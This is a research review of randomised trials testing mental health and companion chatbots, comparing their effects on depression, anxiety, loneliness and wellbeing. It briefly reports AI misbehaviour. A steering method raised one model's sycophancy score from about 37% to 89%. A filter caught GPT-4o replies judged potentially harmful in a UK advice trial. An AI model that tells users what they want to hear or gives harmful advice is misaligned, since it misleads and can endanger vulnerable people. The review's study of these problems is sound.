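Even the depression result is fragile because of dropout. The e-book group lost 31% of its members and the Woebot group only 9%, the reverse of the usual pattern. The researchers filled the gaps with multiple imputation. Lee bounds would instead equalise retention by removing the best or worst scorers, about 24% of the remaining Woebot group. If scores follow a bell curve, this would put the effect between roughly zero and 0.85 SD, before accounting for the small sample.

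Fitzpatrick and colleagues did not register the trial. They considered it exempt because the students were not a clinical population, although nearly half had moderately severe or severe depression scores. At least one author was affiliated with Woebot Labs, the chatbot's maker. The trial was a promising pilot, and much of its fame comes from being early. Woebot is no longer available, according to *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health*.

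Reviewers who pool chatbot trials report larger effects on depression than reviewers of mental health apps in general. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, a review of reviews, describes a meta-analysis that found a benefit of 0.61 SD for depression but small or non-significant effects on anxiety, stress and wellbeing. These figures match those in Feng and colleagues' 2025 analysis of trials in young people. Another review put the effect on depression at 0.46 to 0.64 across trials of the chatbots Woebot, Wysa and Youper.

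These effects are around twice the 0.28 that Linardon and colleagues found for apps, and small trials probably explain part of the gap. Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) point out in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* that the typical trial in Li and colleagues' 2023 meta-analysis had 148 participants and lasted four weeks. With 74 people per group, only estimates above about 0.32 SD are statistically significant, so publication bias could inflate the average considerably.

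The contrast between depression and anxiety is harder to interpret. Chatbots may relieve depression more than anxiety, or trials may have been easier to publish when their depression results were good. The larger trials described below did not find the same contrast.

### Large effects against a waitlist

Therabot, which uses generative AI to write its replies, has produced some of the largest effects so far. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau et al., 2025) reports on 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Compared with a waitlist, Therabot reduced symptoms by about 0.6 to 0.9 SD, two to three times the average for apps.

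Two features of the trial would push the result up. All the participants had marked symptoms, unlike those in many app trials. The average effect was 0.46 in app trials limited to people with mild to severe depression, so choosing distressed participants could account for part of the difference. The researchers also prompted people every day to use the chatbot, whereas ordinary users would have to remember to use it.

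The Therabot trial was also small. Even if all 210 people had contributed to a single result, the confidence interval around an effect of 0.8 would run from about 0.5 to 1.1. The results for each condition come from fewer people and are less certain, so Therabot's true effects could be much closer to those of other products.

A generative chatbot may also help people more than a scripted one. If someone mentions a quarrel with a sister, it can ask a sensible question about it instead of moving on to the next exercise, and this may keep the person talking. The Therabot trial cannot show whether generative AI has this advantage, because it compared the chatbot with a waitlist. The Therabot group also had daily prompts and the hope that a new technology would help, and waiting may have made the other group improve less.

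Researchers can test the value of generative AI by comparing two versions of the same chatbot. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* describes a trial in which researchers assigned 160 adults to a generative or a rules-based version of Woebot. Neither the participants nor the researchers were supposed to know who had which version, and the researchers posted their plan before recruiting. The trial lasted only two weeks and mainly examined safety and user experience. With about 80 people per group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.44 SD and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller.

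A trial that compares a chatbot with no treatment is still relevant to people who would otherwise get no help. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, which developed and tested Therabot, estimates that there are 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider in the US (Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025)). For people without other help, the main uncertainty is whether a team that did not build the chatbot would get the same result.

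Not every measure improves in trials with a waitlist. In a trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app with an AI chatbot, 486 students received the app or joined a waitlist. Positive mood improved in the app group, but negative mood did not. If the students had given more favourable answers just because they had received an app, both kinds of mood should have improved. But negative mood may have stayed the same because the students had little of it to begin with. Some of the authors held shares in the company behind the app.

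### Six months with Mindsurf in Mexico

Angelucci and colleagues ran the largest of these trials. It had 1,964 participants, about 13 times as many as the typical trial in Li and colleagues' review. The participants were Mexican women aged 18 to 50, recruited through Facebook and Instagram. All had at least mild distress, and none came from the richest households. Half received free access to the paid version of Mindsurf, an app with an AI chatbot. The other half, the control group, spent six months on a waitlist before receiving the same access.

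Access to the app improved a combined index of depression, anxiety, stress and wellbeing by 0.29 SD over the six months. The effect on depression was 0.31 at one month and 0.27 at six months, while the effect on anxiety stayed at about 0.20. Across the three surveys, 50% of the women with the app had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of those without it, a difference of about one woman in eight.

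Severe depression and severe anxiety were also less common in the app group. This is reassuring about harm, although a few people could have got worse even as the group improved overall. The researchers could not read the conversations to check for bad advice.

In the trial, 95% of participants completed the survey at one month and 82% at six months, with no sign that either group dropped out faster. Retention may have been high partly because the researchers enrolled only women who signed a pledge to take part. About a tenth of those who had completed the first survey did not sign, and the women who did may also have been more conscientious than a typical app user.

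Use of the app fell much faster than survey completion. Of the women in the app group, 82% used it in the first week, 36% in week 8 and 10% in week 26. Average use over six months of access was 242 minutes.

### Does the benefit depend on continued use?

Angelucci and colleagues tested this with a second randomisation. After three months, half of the app group kept full access for another three months, while the other half kept only the mood diary. The women with longer access used the app 39% more, an extra 68 minutes on average, but at six months their mental health, sleep and daily habits were no better than those of the women who kept only the diary.

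This is stronger evidence than a comparison of heavy and light users, because the researchers randomly chose who kept access. But with about 490 women in each half, they could have missed an added benefit of less than about 0.2 SD. Most women had already lost interest by the third month, so the experiment also provides little evidence about the first few weeks of use, which may have been essential.

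The researchers think the benefit lasted because women learned habits that they kept after they stopped using the app. Women in the app group reported more use of breathing exercises, regular sleep routines and writing about their feelings. The researchers had not planned to analyse these practices, but the explanation is plausible because cognitive behavioural therapy is meant to teach skills that people can use on their own.

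The six-month wait may have discouraged women in the comparison group from seeking other help right up to the final survey, which would make the app's benefit seem more lasting than it was. About 15% of the comparison group had seen a therapist in the previous month, compared with about 20% of the app group. Angelucci and colleagues interpret this as the app encouraging therapy, perhaps by making symptoms more manageable, but the same gap would appear if some women on the waitlist put off therapy because they expected a free app. Therapy probably explains little of the improvement, since the researchers estimated that it accounted for at most 5% of the app's effect.

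### Were the women trying to please the researchers?

The women knew whether they had received the app, so gratitude could have influenced their answers. Angelucci and colleagues tested for this by telling a random subset of participants the study's main hypothesis. If women were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, the app should have appeared to work better among those who knew the hypothesis, but it did not.

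Two other checks supported the same conclusion. The effect was no larger among women who tended to give socially approved answers, and having the app did not change how much women valued taking part in the study.

The researchers also cite outcomes that are harder to fake, such as sleep duration, which they calculated from bedtimes and waking times, and reaction times on a computer task. This argument is weaker because the women reported their own bedtimes and, across all the surveys, the app had no significant effect on the task.

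Together, the checks make it unlikely that deliberate politeness explains the whole benefit. They do not rule out a digital placebo effect, which can occur even when people are not trying to please anyone.

The analysis plan also gives some protection against selective reporting. The researchers filed it before collecting any data and made mental health the primary set of outcomes. Before the final survey, when they could have seen the earlier results, they amended the plan to specify what they would examine at six months. It therefore protects the one- and two-month results better than the six-month results. But every survey used the same four mental health questionnaires, which left little room to choose a flattering measure.

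The researchers also asked economists, mental health specialists and others to predict the results, and received 126 responses. Such forecasts stop people from claiming afterwards that a result was obvious, but they cannot confirm the result. Experts expected a benefit of 0.13 SD after three weeks and 0.12 after eight, less than half of what the trial found. These predictions were also below the 0.28 average from app trials, perhaps because the experts distrusted those trials. Their prediction of use was close, at 33% of women active at eight weeks compared with an actual 36%.

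Angelucci and colleagues declared no financial ties, which makes their trial more independent than most tests of chatbots. But they tested the whole Mindsurf app, which combines the chatbot with a mood diary, self-assessments and guided exercises. Users spent most of their time on conversations and exercises, and scripted exercises alone might have worked as well. The company also restricts the chatbot to mental health topics, so the result does not apply directly to an assistant that will discuss anything.

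### A chatbot against group therapy

In 2026, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues published *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* in *JAMA Network Open*. They randomised 995 distressed Israeli university students to a chatbot called Kai, human-led group therapy or a waitlist. After 12 weeks, the Kai group scored 2.17 points lower on the GAD-7 anxiety questionnaire than the therapy group.

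The Kai group also scored 2.15 points lower than the waitlist group, which means that group therapy did no better than waiting. A second paper, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, gives the average scores for 977 students in what appears to be the same trial:

| Group | Anxiety at the start | Anxiety after 12 weeks | Change |
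|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | −0.91 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | +1.18 |
| Waitlist | 7.50 | 8.66 | +1.16 |

More than half of Kai's advantage came from the other groups getting worse. Exams or the conflict in the region may have made students more anxious, and Kai may have protected its users from some of that increase. But the therapy left anxiety no lower than the waitlist did, so it was a weak comparison for that outcome.

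The therapy seems to have been delivered with reasonable care. Licensed psychologists led 12 weekly 90-minute sessions, although each group had about 20 members. Students attended 10.3 sessions on average, and 91.1% called them helpful.

Group therapy did reduce depression, and Kai's advantage over it on that outcome was much smaller. The Kai group ended 1.91 points below the waitlist group on the PHQ-9 but only 0.65 points below the therapy group. Shoshani and colleagues required stronger evidence than usual because they were testing five outcomes, and the 0.65-point difference did not meet that standard. On the 100-point wellbeing scale, Kai's advantage was 8.9 points over the waitlist and 5.6 over therapy.

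Only 7.3% of waitlisted students who started above the cut-off for clinical anxiety were below it 12 weeks later, which is puzzling because regression to the mean would normally bring down a larger share. In the same group, 54.3% of students who started above the cut-off for post-traumatic stress had fallen below it. A difficult term might have raised anxiety in particular, but the contrast is large enough to justify repeating the trial.

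The papers also differ on the number of students randomised. The first reports 995 and the second 977, with scores for all 977 after 12 weeks, so the later analysis may leave out 18 students. Only 64.4% of the 977 took part in the follow-up three months after treatment. Kai still had an advantage over group therapy on anxiety at that point, but the difference in depression was not significant.

Shoshani and colleagues describe their trial as preregistered, but its ISRCTN entry, *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), shows that data collection began on 10 April 2025 and registration followed on 12 May. The registration therefore missed the medical journals' deadline. This matters less than registering after a trial has ended, because no student could have finished the 12-week program by 12 May. The entry also lists substance use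 among the problems to be studied, so readers should expect results on that too.

Researchers at Reichman University in Israel led the trial. To limit bias, a research assistant with no ties to Kai's maker ran the randomisation, and the analysts did not know which group was which. These steps guard against bias in assigning participants and analysing results, but not in choosing the comparison and outcomes.

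The Kai trial also seems to contradict the Mexican evidence on continued use, because Shoshani and colleagues found that students who sent more messages improved more. Lonelier students wrote about twice as much as less lonely ones, and their anxiety fell further. But the trial did not randomise how many messages students sent, so the second randomisation in Mexico is better evidence about the effect of extra use, although it covers only the later months.

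Before the Kai trial, researchers had reported that four weeks of Woebot treated depression no less effectively than clinician-led group therapy. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* notes that the researchers gave neither an effect size nor a significance test. Without a confidence interval, readers cannot tell whether the two treatments were equally effective or the trial was too small to detect a difference.

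### No benefit for pregnant women and new mothers

In November, Yesil (2026) reported in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* that a year-long US trial of a generative AI chatbot found no mental health benefit. The researchers enrolled 400 people from racial and ethnic minorities who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got the chatbot, and the other half got a children's book every month.

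After 12 months, the chatbot group scored 0.23 points lower on the PHQ-9, with a confidence interval from 1.05 points lower to 0.59 higher. The chatbot is therefore unlikely to reduce depression by as much as apps do on average, about 1.4 points. On the GAD-7, the chatbot group scored 0.10 points higher, with an interval from 0.77 lower to 0.96 higher.

The result applies to chatbots like the one tested, apparently Rosie, which answers questions about pregnancy, parenting and child development and does not teach therapy techniques. Veeva's *Rosie the Chatbot* lists a trial with 400 participants and almost the same entry criteria, and an earlier pilot, *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers*, also used monthly children's books as the comparison. The main trial did not require participants to be distressed, so many probably had few symptoms to relieve.

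Woebot did far better with new mothers. *Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety* (Ajayi, Kueper and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a waitlist in 184 women who had given birth within the past six months and had screened positive for symptoms of postnatal depression. Woebot had large effects on scores from several questionnaires after two weeks, and the improvements lasted to the end of the six-week program, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Mental health chatbot Woebot shown to help with postpartum depression and anxiety*.

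The choice of a waitlist or children's books as the control may not explain the whole gap between these trials. Ajayi and colleagues tested a therapy program for six weeks in women with symptoms, while the Rosie trial tested an information service for a year in a broader group. Any of these differences could also have produced a larger effect for Woebot.

In the Rosie trial, parents who made more use of the chatbot slept longer but had higher anxiety scores. Anxious parents may have asked more questions, or the chatbot's answers may have given parents more to worry about.

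### Do stronger comparisons shrink the effect?

Chatbots built for mental health probably help, but the evidence is thinner than for apps. The table gives effects in standard deviations (SDs), with positive numbers favouring the chatbot. The effects for Kai are the differences in points divided by the SD of final scores, and those for Rosie are based on an assumed SD of 5.

| Chatbot | Comparison | Effect on depression | Effect on anxiety |
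|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waitlist | Between 0.6 and 0.9 | Between 0.6 and 0.9 |
| Mindsurf | Waitlist | 0.27 to 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Kai | Waitlist | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Kai | Group therapy | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Woebot (2017) | E-book | 0.44 | No clear effect |
| Rosie | Children's books | 0.05 | −0.02 |

The two Kai rows are the most useful because one trial tested the same chatbot against both a weak and a strong comparison. Its effect on depression was about two-thirds smaller against group therapy, a steeper fall than in most of the app reviews described earlier. Its effect on anxiety did not shrink, because group therapy had not reduced anxiety, and an active comparison makes a benefit harder to show only if it improves the outcome being measured.

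Differences between the other rows could have many causes. The 2017 Woebot trial found a larger effect on depression against an e-book than the Mindsurf trial found against a waitlist, although one would expect the reverse. Sample size may matter more here than the type of comparison, since Woebot's estimate comes from 70 students with uneven dropout and Mindsurf's comes from nearly 2,000 women.

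None of these trials shows whether a purpose-built chatbot adds anything to the general assistant that many people already have. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test, which randomised 185 adults to a generative therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires only. The design suits the question, but with about 62 people per group, the trial can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. Detecting a more realistic difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the chatbots would take about 390 people per group.

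## What does one conversation with a general-purpose chatbot do?

Talking to a general-purpose chatbot about a personal problem for 20 minutes appears to improve wellbeing no more than talking to it about a hobby. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in a randomised trial of 2,302 adults (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). Other experiments have found that people feel happier or less lonely straight after a chatbot session, but those experiments used different comparisons and most did not check whether the effect lasted.

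### Nine versions of a 20-minute conversation

Luettgau and colleagues recruited a broadly representative UK sample through Prolific in July 2025. Participants completed wellbeing questionnaires, chose a topic (health, careers or relationships), and answered 16 questions about possible problems in that area, such as whether they often felt lonely or had picked the wrong career. The researchers then randomly assigned them to nine groups of about 256 people.

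People in eight groups talked to GPT-4o, a model that many ChatGPT users had at the time, about a problem. The chatbot's hidden instructions differed between groups in three ways. In half the groups, they included a long list of precautions, such as giving only evidence-based advice and referring people to experts when necessary. Half the groups got specific, practical steps, while the others got whatever advice a good friend might offer. In half the groups, the chatbot had the person's demographic details and questionnaire scores.

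The three features, each with two settings, made eight groups, so the researchers could test each feature by comparing about 1,000 people who had it with about 1,000 who did not. A ninth group talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest.

Participants repeated the questionnaires right after the conversation and again two to three weeks later. About 95% returned for the follow-up, which paid more per hour than the first session. Dropout was similar across groups, so it is unlikely to explain the results.

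### Most people said they took the advice

At the follow-up, 75.6% of people in the eight advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. The hobby group also received advice because GPT-4o gives it without being asked, and it made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange in those conversations. The trial therefore compared a lot of advice about problems with less advice about hobbies.

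These figures depend on what people remembered and were willing to admit. Somebody who had planned to walk every evening but went only once could reasonably have answered yes. The rates by topic were 73.0% for health, 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers. All three are below the overall rate of 75.6%, so the researchers probably calculated them from a different set of participants.

People did not seem more cautious when more was at stake. GPT-4o, which had also given the advice, rated how consequential, reversible and time-consuming each conversation's main suggestion was. More than 60% of people followed even high-stakes advice. Of the three features, only personalisation clearly affected the share of people who followed the advice, raising it from 73.6% to 77.7%.

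### Ninety questions in one score

The researchers measured wellbeing with about ten questionnaires covering depression, anxiety, physical symptoms, sleep, mood, work and social life. They combined 90 questions into one score using **factor analysis**, a method that looks for a hidden quantity behind the tendency of people who answer one question favourably to answer others favourably too. The score is a weighted sum:

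score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₉₀*z*₉₀

Each *z* is how far a person's answer is from the average, in standard deviations, and each weight *w* is larger for questions more closely related to the hidden quantity. The researchers calculated the weights from the first set of answers and used the same weights for later sets, so a person's score could change only if their answers did.

A single score avoids the false positives that can come from testing ten questionnaires separately. It also averages out much of the random error in individual answers. People's scores on different occasions correlated at 0.89 or higher, which makes small changes easier to detect.

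The combined score leaves out most of what the questions measure. The researchers limited the analysis to one factor, which explained 27.3% of the variation in people's answers. If advice made people less lonely but kept them awake worrying about work, the combined score might not change.

The score also mixes questions about the present moment with questions about things that cannot change in 20 minutes, such as recent sleep. Suppose a fifth of the questions ask about current mood, only those answers can change, and all 90 questions count equally. A typical question correlates at about 0.52 with the factor (the square root of 0.273). A fall of 0.09 in the combined score would then mean the mood answers fell by 0.09 × 0.52 ÷ 0.2, or about 0.23 SD. A small immediate change in the score could therefore reflect a larger change in mood.

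The paper mentions no preregistration, so readers cannot check whether the researchers had planned to use this score. Two authors were affiliated with Limbic AI, which develops AI for mental health care.

### Advice compared with small talk

The table gives the differences between the advice groups and the hobby group. A negative wellbeing figure means the advice groups did worse. The intervals are Bayesian, so under the researchers' model, the true difference has a 95% probability of lying inside each one.

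| Outcome | Difference from the hobby group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed the advice | +16 percentage points | +10 to +22 |
| Wellbeing straight after the conversation | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Wellbeing after two to three weeks | −0.02 | −0.07 to +0.04 |
| Wellbeing after two to three weeks, personalised advice only | 0.00 | −0.06 to +0.06 |

One unit on such a score is usually about one standard deviation, so the immediate difference is small. The average person in the advice groups would be ahead of about 46% of the hobby group. The difference is also unsurprising, because twenty minutes on a bad marriage or a stalled career could lower anyone's mood, while talking about gardening may have distracted people from the problems they had just answered questions about.

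The follow-up result is more informative because its interval is narrow. A lasting advantage over the hobby conversation of more than about 0.04 is unlikely. Apps have an effect of about 0.28 on depression, but mostly against weaker comparisons and after weeks of use.

The statistical model split each group into people who later followed the advice and people who did not, which could have distorted these estimates. If it gave the two parts equal weight, the result would differ from an ordinary intention-to-treat comparison, because more people followed advice in the advice groups. But reweighting the published estimates by the share who followed the advice changes the differences by only about 0.01.

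Personalised advice left people slightly better off at follow-up than advice without personal details (by 0.05, interval 0.01 to 0.08). But people given personalised advice did no better than the hobby group.

### Does the trial support its title?

The paper's full title ends with the claim that advice from AI "does not improve their well-being". The trial cannot establish this because every participant talked to a chatbot. It shows that advice improved well-being no more than small talk with the same chatbot did, which is roughly the conclusion given in the abstract.

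At follow-up, wellbeing in both conditions was roughly back at its starting level. If people would have stayed at that level without any conversation, neither kind of conversation had a lasting effect. If their wellbeing would otherwise have fallen by 0.2, both kinds helped by 0.2. The first seems more likely, since there is no obvious reason why the wellbeing of a representative sample would have fallen that July, but confirming it would require a comparison group that had no conversation.

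The same gap affects the researchers' suggestion that the hobby conversation gave people a temporary lift. Scores can improve simply because people answer the same questions again. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) found that loneliness fell over a week even in a group that only completed a short daily questionnaire.

The trial also cannot show whether acting on the advice helps, because it did not randomly assign people to follow it. People who followed the advice improved more than those who did not, by 0.11 at follow-up overall and by 0.17 in the group given advice about hobbies. This may only mean that people who were ready to make changes were already likely to feel better. The results do not support Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, which said the trial "suggests" that following AI advice is not likely to improve your life.

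Even if following the advice raised wellbeing by 0.11, the trial would probably not have detected it. The share of participants who followed advice was 16 percentage points higher in the advice groups than in the hobby group, which would raise the advice groups' average wellbeing by only 0.16 × 0.11, or about 0.02, well within the margin of error.

### Harm, with a filter in place

Luettgau and colleagues used a separate AI model to check every reply before participants saw it. When this model flagged a reply as harmful, GPT-4o wrote a new one. The researchers reviewed the flagged replies afterwards and judged that, without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message.

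That count leaves out any harmful replies that the filter missed. The researchers trained the filter on experts' ratings, and those experts often disagreed about what was harmful, especially in mental health. Ordinary ChatGPT users did not have this filter, so the trial provides weaker evidence about GPT-4o's safety than about its benefits.

The researchers also checked whether participants got worse, using two-question versions of the PHQ-9 and GAD-7. In every group, about 6% to 8% of participants moved into the range that suggests a clinical problem, and a similar share had a clear rise in symptoms. These rates did not differ detectably between the advice and hobby groups, but with only about 240 people in the hobby group at follow-up, the trial could have missed a difference of around three percentage points. Some people would have got worse even without talking to a chatbot.

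For ethical reasons, the researchers studied a single structured conversation in the general population. Their results therefore provide little evidence about people in crisis who talk to a chatbot for hours, or about daily use, which the Institute tested in a separate month-long trial.

### Experiments that measured people straight away

De Freitas and colleagues looked for a more immediate effect. In one experiment, they randomly assigned 1,381 people to chat for 15 minutes with one of three chatbots, all based on GPT-4. The first had instructions to be a caring, friendly companion. The second would help with any topic but showed no emotion. The third could only do arithmetic, convert units and correct grammar. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale just before and just after the chat.

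| Chatbot | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring companion | 36.3 | 27.5 | −8.7 |
| Unemotional assistant | 35.8 | 33.7 | −2.1 |
| Very limited chatbot | 36.6 | 37.1 | +0.5 |

The researchers calculated the companion's advantage over the limited chatbot as 0.50 SD, using the standard deviation of the changes in loneliness. App trials usually use the standard deviation of the loneliness scores themselves, which gives about 0.3. In a further experiment, 713 people rated their loneliness only afterwards, and the companion again did better, so the result did not depend on making people think about loneliness beforehand.

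The very limited chatbot was a poor substitute for company, and it may have annoyed people by refusing to chat for 15 minutes. The unemotional assistant is a fairer comparison, and the companion's clear advantage over it suggests that a caring style matters. But neither the assistant nor the companion closely resembles ChatGPT, which is usually warmer than the assistant and, unlike the companion, does not present itself as a friend called Jessie.

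An earlier experiment by the same team compared a chatbot with other ways of spending 15 minutes. Loneliness fell by 6.8 points after talking to the chatbot, 7.1 after talking to another participant and 3.1 after watching YouTube, and it rose by 4.9 among people told to sit alone without any device. Sitting alone is a very weak comparison for a chatbot. Only 54 people used the chatbot and 46 talked to a person, too few to show that the two are equally good. The main analysis excluded about half of the recruits, mostly for misunderstanding a question about the study, but the results were similar when they were included.

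Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, compared short GPT-4 conversations with writing about the same topics. People were happier immediately after the conversations than after writing, especially when the topic was unpleasant, such as guilt or depression. GPT-4 tended to match users' tone while staying a little more positive, and on unpleasant topics the users' messages gradually became more positive too.

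This study is weaker evidence than it looks because its two groups do not seem to have been assigned at random. The chatbot group was 43% women with an average age of 45, while the writing group was 62% women with an average age of 37. Random assignment would almost never produce gaps that large in groups of 334 and 193. The analysis adjusted for age, gender, education and depression, but the groups may still differ in other ways. The writing was also brief, at about 12 words per topic.

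Heffner and colleagues found the largest benefit for unpleasant topics, but Luettgau and colleagues found that people felt worse after discussing problems than after discussing hobbies. These results are compatible, because talking to a chatbot about a break-up could be better than writing about it alone and still be less pleasant than talking about football.

A chatbot may do more when it leads people through an exercise. In *Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning in Life*, Schöne and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots in a preregistered experiment with 2,922 people. One encouraged them to savour good experiences, and another to express gratitude to a friend or relative. All four improved mood, life satisfaction, anxiety and other outcomes compared with a control chatbot. According to Stanford's page on the study, the gains are short-term and do not extend to all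 emotional support from AI. People who bring a problem to a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT may not be given an exercise like these.

*AI-assisted venting can boost psychological well-being, study suggests* (Dolan, 2024) describes research in which venting to a chatbot reduced anger and frustration but not loneliness.

Assigning people to a chatbot may affect what they get from it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Participants rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had said they preferred AI. The study measured the quality of the conversation, not wellbeing, but the finding matters for the advice trial, whose participants had no choice about talking to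 GPT-4o. That trial's average result could understate any benefit to people who would have turned to a chatbot anyway, because it includes people who would rather have called a friend.

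## What do weeks of daily conversation do?

In four randomised trials, people who talked to a chatbot every day for two to four weeks were no less lonely afterwards than their comparison groups. The largest trial also measured broader wellbeing and found no benefit from a friendlier chatbot, but the friendlier chatbot did leave people more attached to it and keener to use AI for company in future. Two of the trials gave every participant a chatbot, so they can show which kind of chatbot or conversation is better, but not whether daily conversation is better than none.

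### What participants did each day

Only one of the four trials tested ChatGPT itself. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, with the GPT-4o model, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, making nine groups of about 109 people. The trial produced more than 300,000 messages, about 11 per person per day. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), also analyses how people use ChatGPT outside the trial.

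After the survey of 2,028 UK adults that opened this report, Kirk and colleagues had the same people talk to Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download and modify, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly varied how hard the chatbot tried to befriend people and whether it remembered earlier conversations. They also randomly assigned half the participants to talk about their health, careers and relationships, and the other half to debate UK policies with a chatbot that always argued for them.

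The other two trials were much smaller, but some of their participants had no chatbot. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester university students. One group chatted with Sam, a chatbot the researchers designed to act like a caring friend. Another texted a randomly chosen fellow student, and a third wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

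*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. The word games controlled for time spent using language on a screen, but not for having something to confide in.

| Trial | Chatbot | People | Weeks | Comparison | Difference it had an 80% chance of detecting |
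|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | ChatGPT | 981 | 4 | Other modes or topics | 0.22 SD |
| Kirk and colleagues | Modified Llama | 2,028 | 4 | Colder versions, or political topics | 0.14 SD |
| UBC Psychology | Sam | 296 | 2 | Texting a student, or a journal | 0.40 SD |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika | 183 | 3 | Word games | 0.41 SD |

The last column gives the result of the formula given earlier for two groups of the size each trial had, or would have had if it had divided people equally. A trial can detect smaller differences by adjusting for people's starting scores. Kirk and colleagues did so, and their results for emotional health were precise enough to detect a difference of about 0.07 SD.

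Kirk and colleagues also kept most of their participants. Of the 2,028 people who entered, 1,996 had at least one conversation, and 1,820 of those (91%) reached the final session. Dropout was similar across versions of the chatbot, so it is unlikely to have distorted the comparisons. Participants earned £12 an hour plus bonuses for completing each week, which probably helped. Guingrich and Graziano paid participants $110 for completing the full study.

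Both teams preregistered their trials, but the registrations cover different comparisons. Kirk and colleagues planned to compare the friendlier versions of their chatbot with the colder ones, and they listed their later departures from the plan. Guingrich and Graziano registered seven hypotheses, six of which concerned patterns within the Replika group. The seventh compared the two groups, but only on whether people kept using the product after the trial. Their overall comparison of Replika with word games was therefore not a registered hypothesis. This matters less than usual because the comparison found no significant effect, and researchers who select results usually select positive ones.

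### A chatbot in five doses

Kirk and colleagues used a **dose-response** design, which gives different groups different amounts of the same thing. Drug researchers use such designs to find out whether a higher dose works better or starts to do harm. This trial varied the chatbot's friendliness rather than minutes of use.

To control it, the researchers changed the model's internal calculations. Llama processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained an additional list, called a steering vector, on about 16,000 pairs of replies in which one reply was friendly and the other distant. They then added a multiple of this vector to the activations at one of the middle layers:

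steered activations = original activations + *λ* × steering vector

The dose was the multiplier *λ*, set at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Each participant got one of these five versions of the chatbot, and about 400 people used each. At 0, the chatbot was ordinary Llama. At 1, it joked, expressed emotions, talked about experiences it had supposedly had and showed a personal interest in the user. At −1, it was cold and formal. In a separate test of 100 models, the typical model released in 2025 was about as friendly as Llama with *λ* at 0.28.

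Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can talk a chatbot out of them. In simulated conversations, the researchers had the user ask a cold chatbot to behave like a close friend, or a friendly one to behave more like a tool. Models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point friendliness scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. If participants could have changed their chatbot's manner this way, the five groups would have become more alike, making any effect of friendliness harder to detect.

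Steering made the model friendlier, but it also made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% to 88.6% across a slightly wider range of doses than the trial used. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of a warm manner from the effect of being agreed with.

Five doses can reveal a pattern that two would miss. The researchers fitted a curve to the results:

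outcome = *a* + *bλ* + *cλ*² + *dλ*³

If only *b* matters, equal increases in friendliness have equal effects. The other terms allow the curve to bend, so moderate friendliness can be better or worse than either extreme. People found the chatbot most engaging at 0.5 and liked it less at 1, where the researchers suspect its displays of emotion put people off.

The main comparison, which was simpler than the curve, subtracted the average for the two colder versions from the average for the two friendlier ones. This cancels the *λ*² term, because 0.5 and −0.5 have the same square. If ordinary Llama were good for people, and very warm and very cold versions were equally bad, the main comparison would show no effect. Kirk and colleagues partly guarded against this by also treating ordinary Llama as a separate group, and they report that their results were robust.

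### Wellbeing and loneliness barely changed

Kirk and colleagues gave participants 23 questions on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact before and after the month. They reduced the answers to two scores with factor analysis, the method used in the UK advice trial. The emotional health score mainly reflected mood and wellbeing, and the social health score reflected loneliness and contact with other people.

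After four weeks, people with the friendlier chatbots had the same emotional health as people with the colder ones, with a difference of 0.00 SD (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health was 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10). Memory of earlier conversations made no difference to either score.

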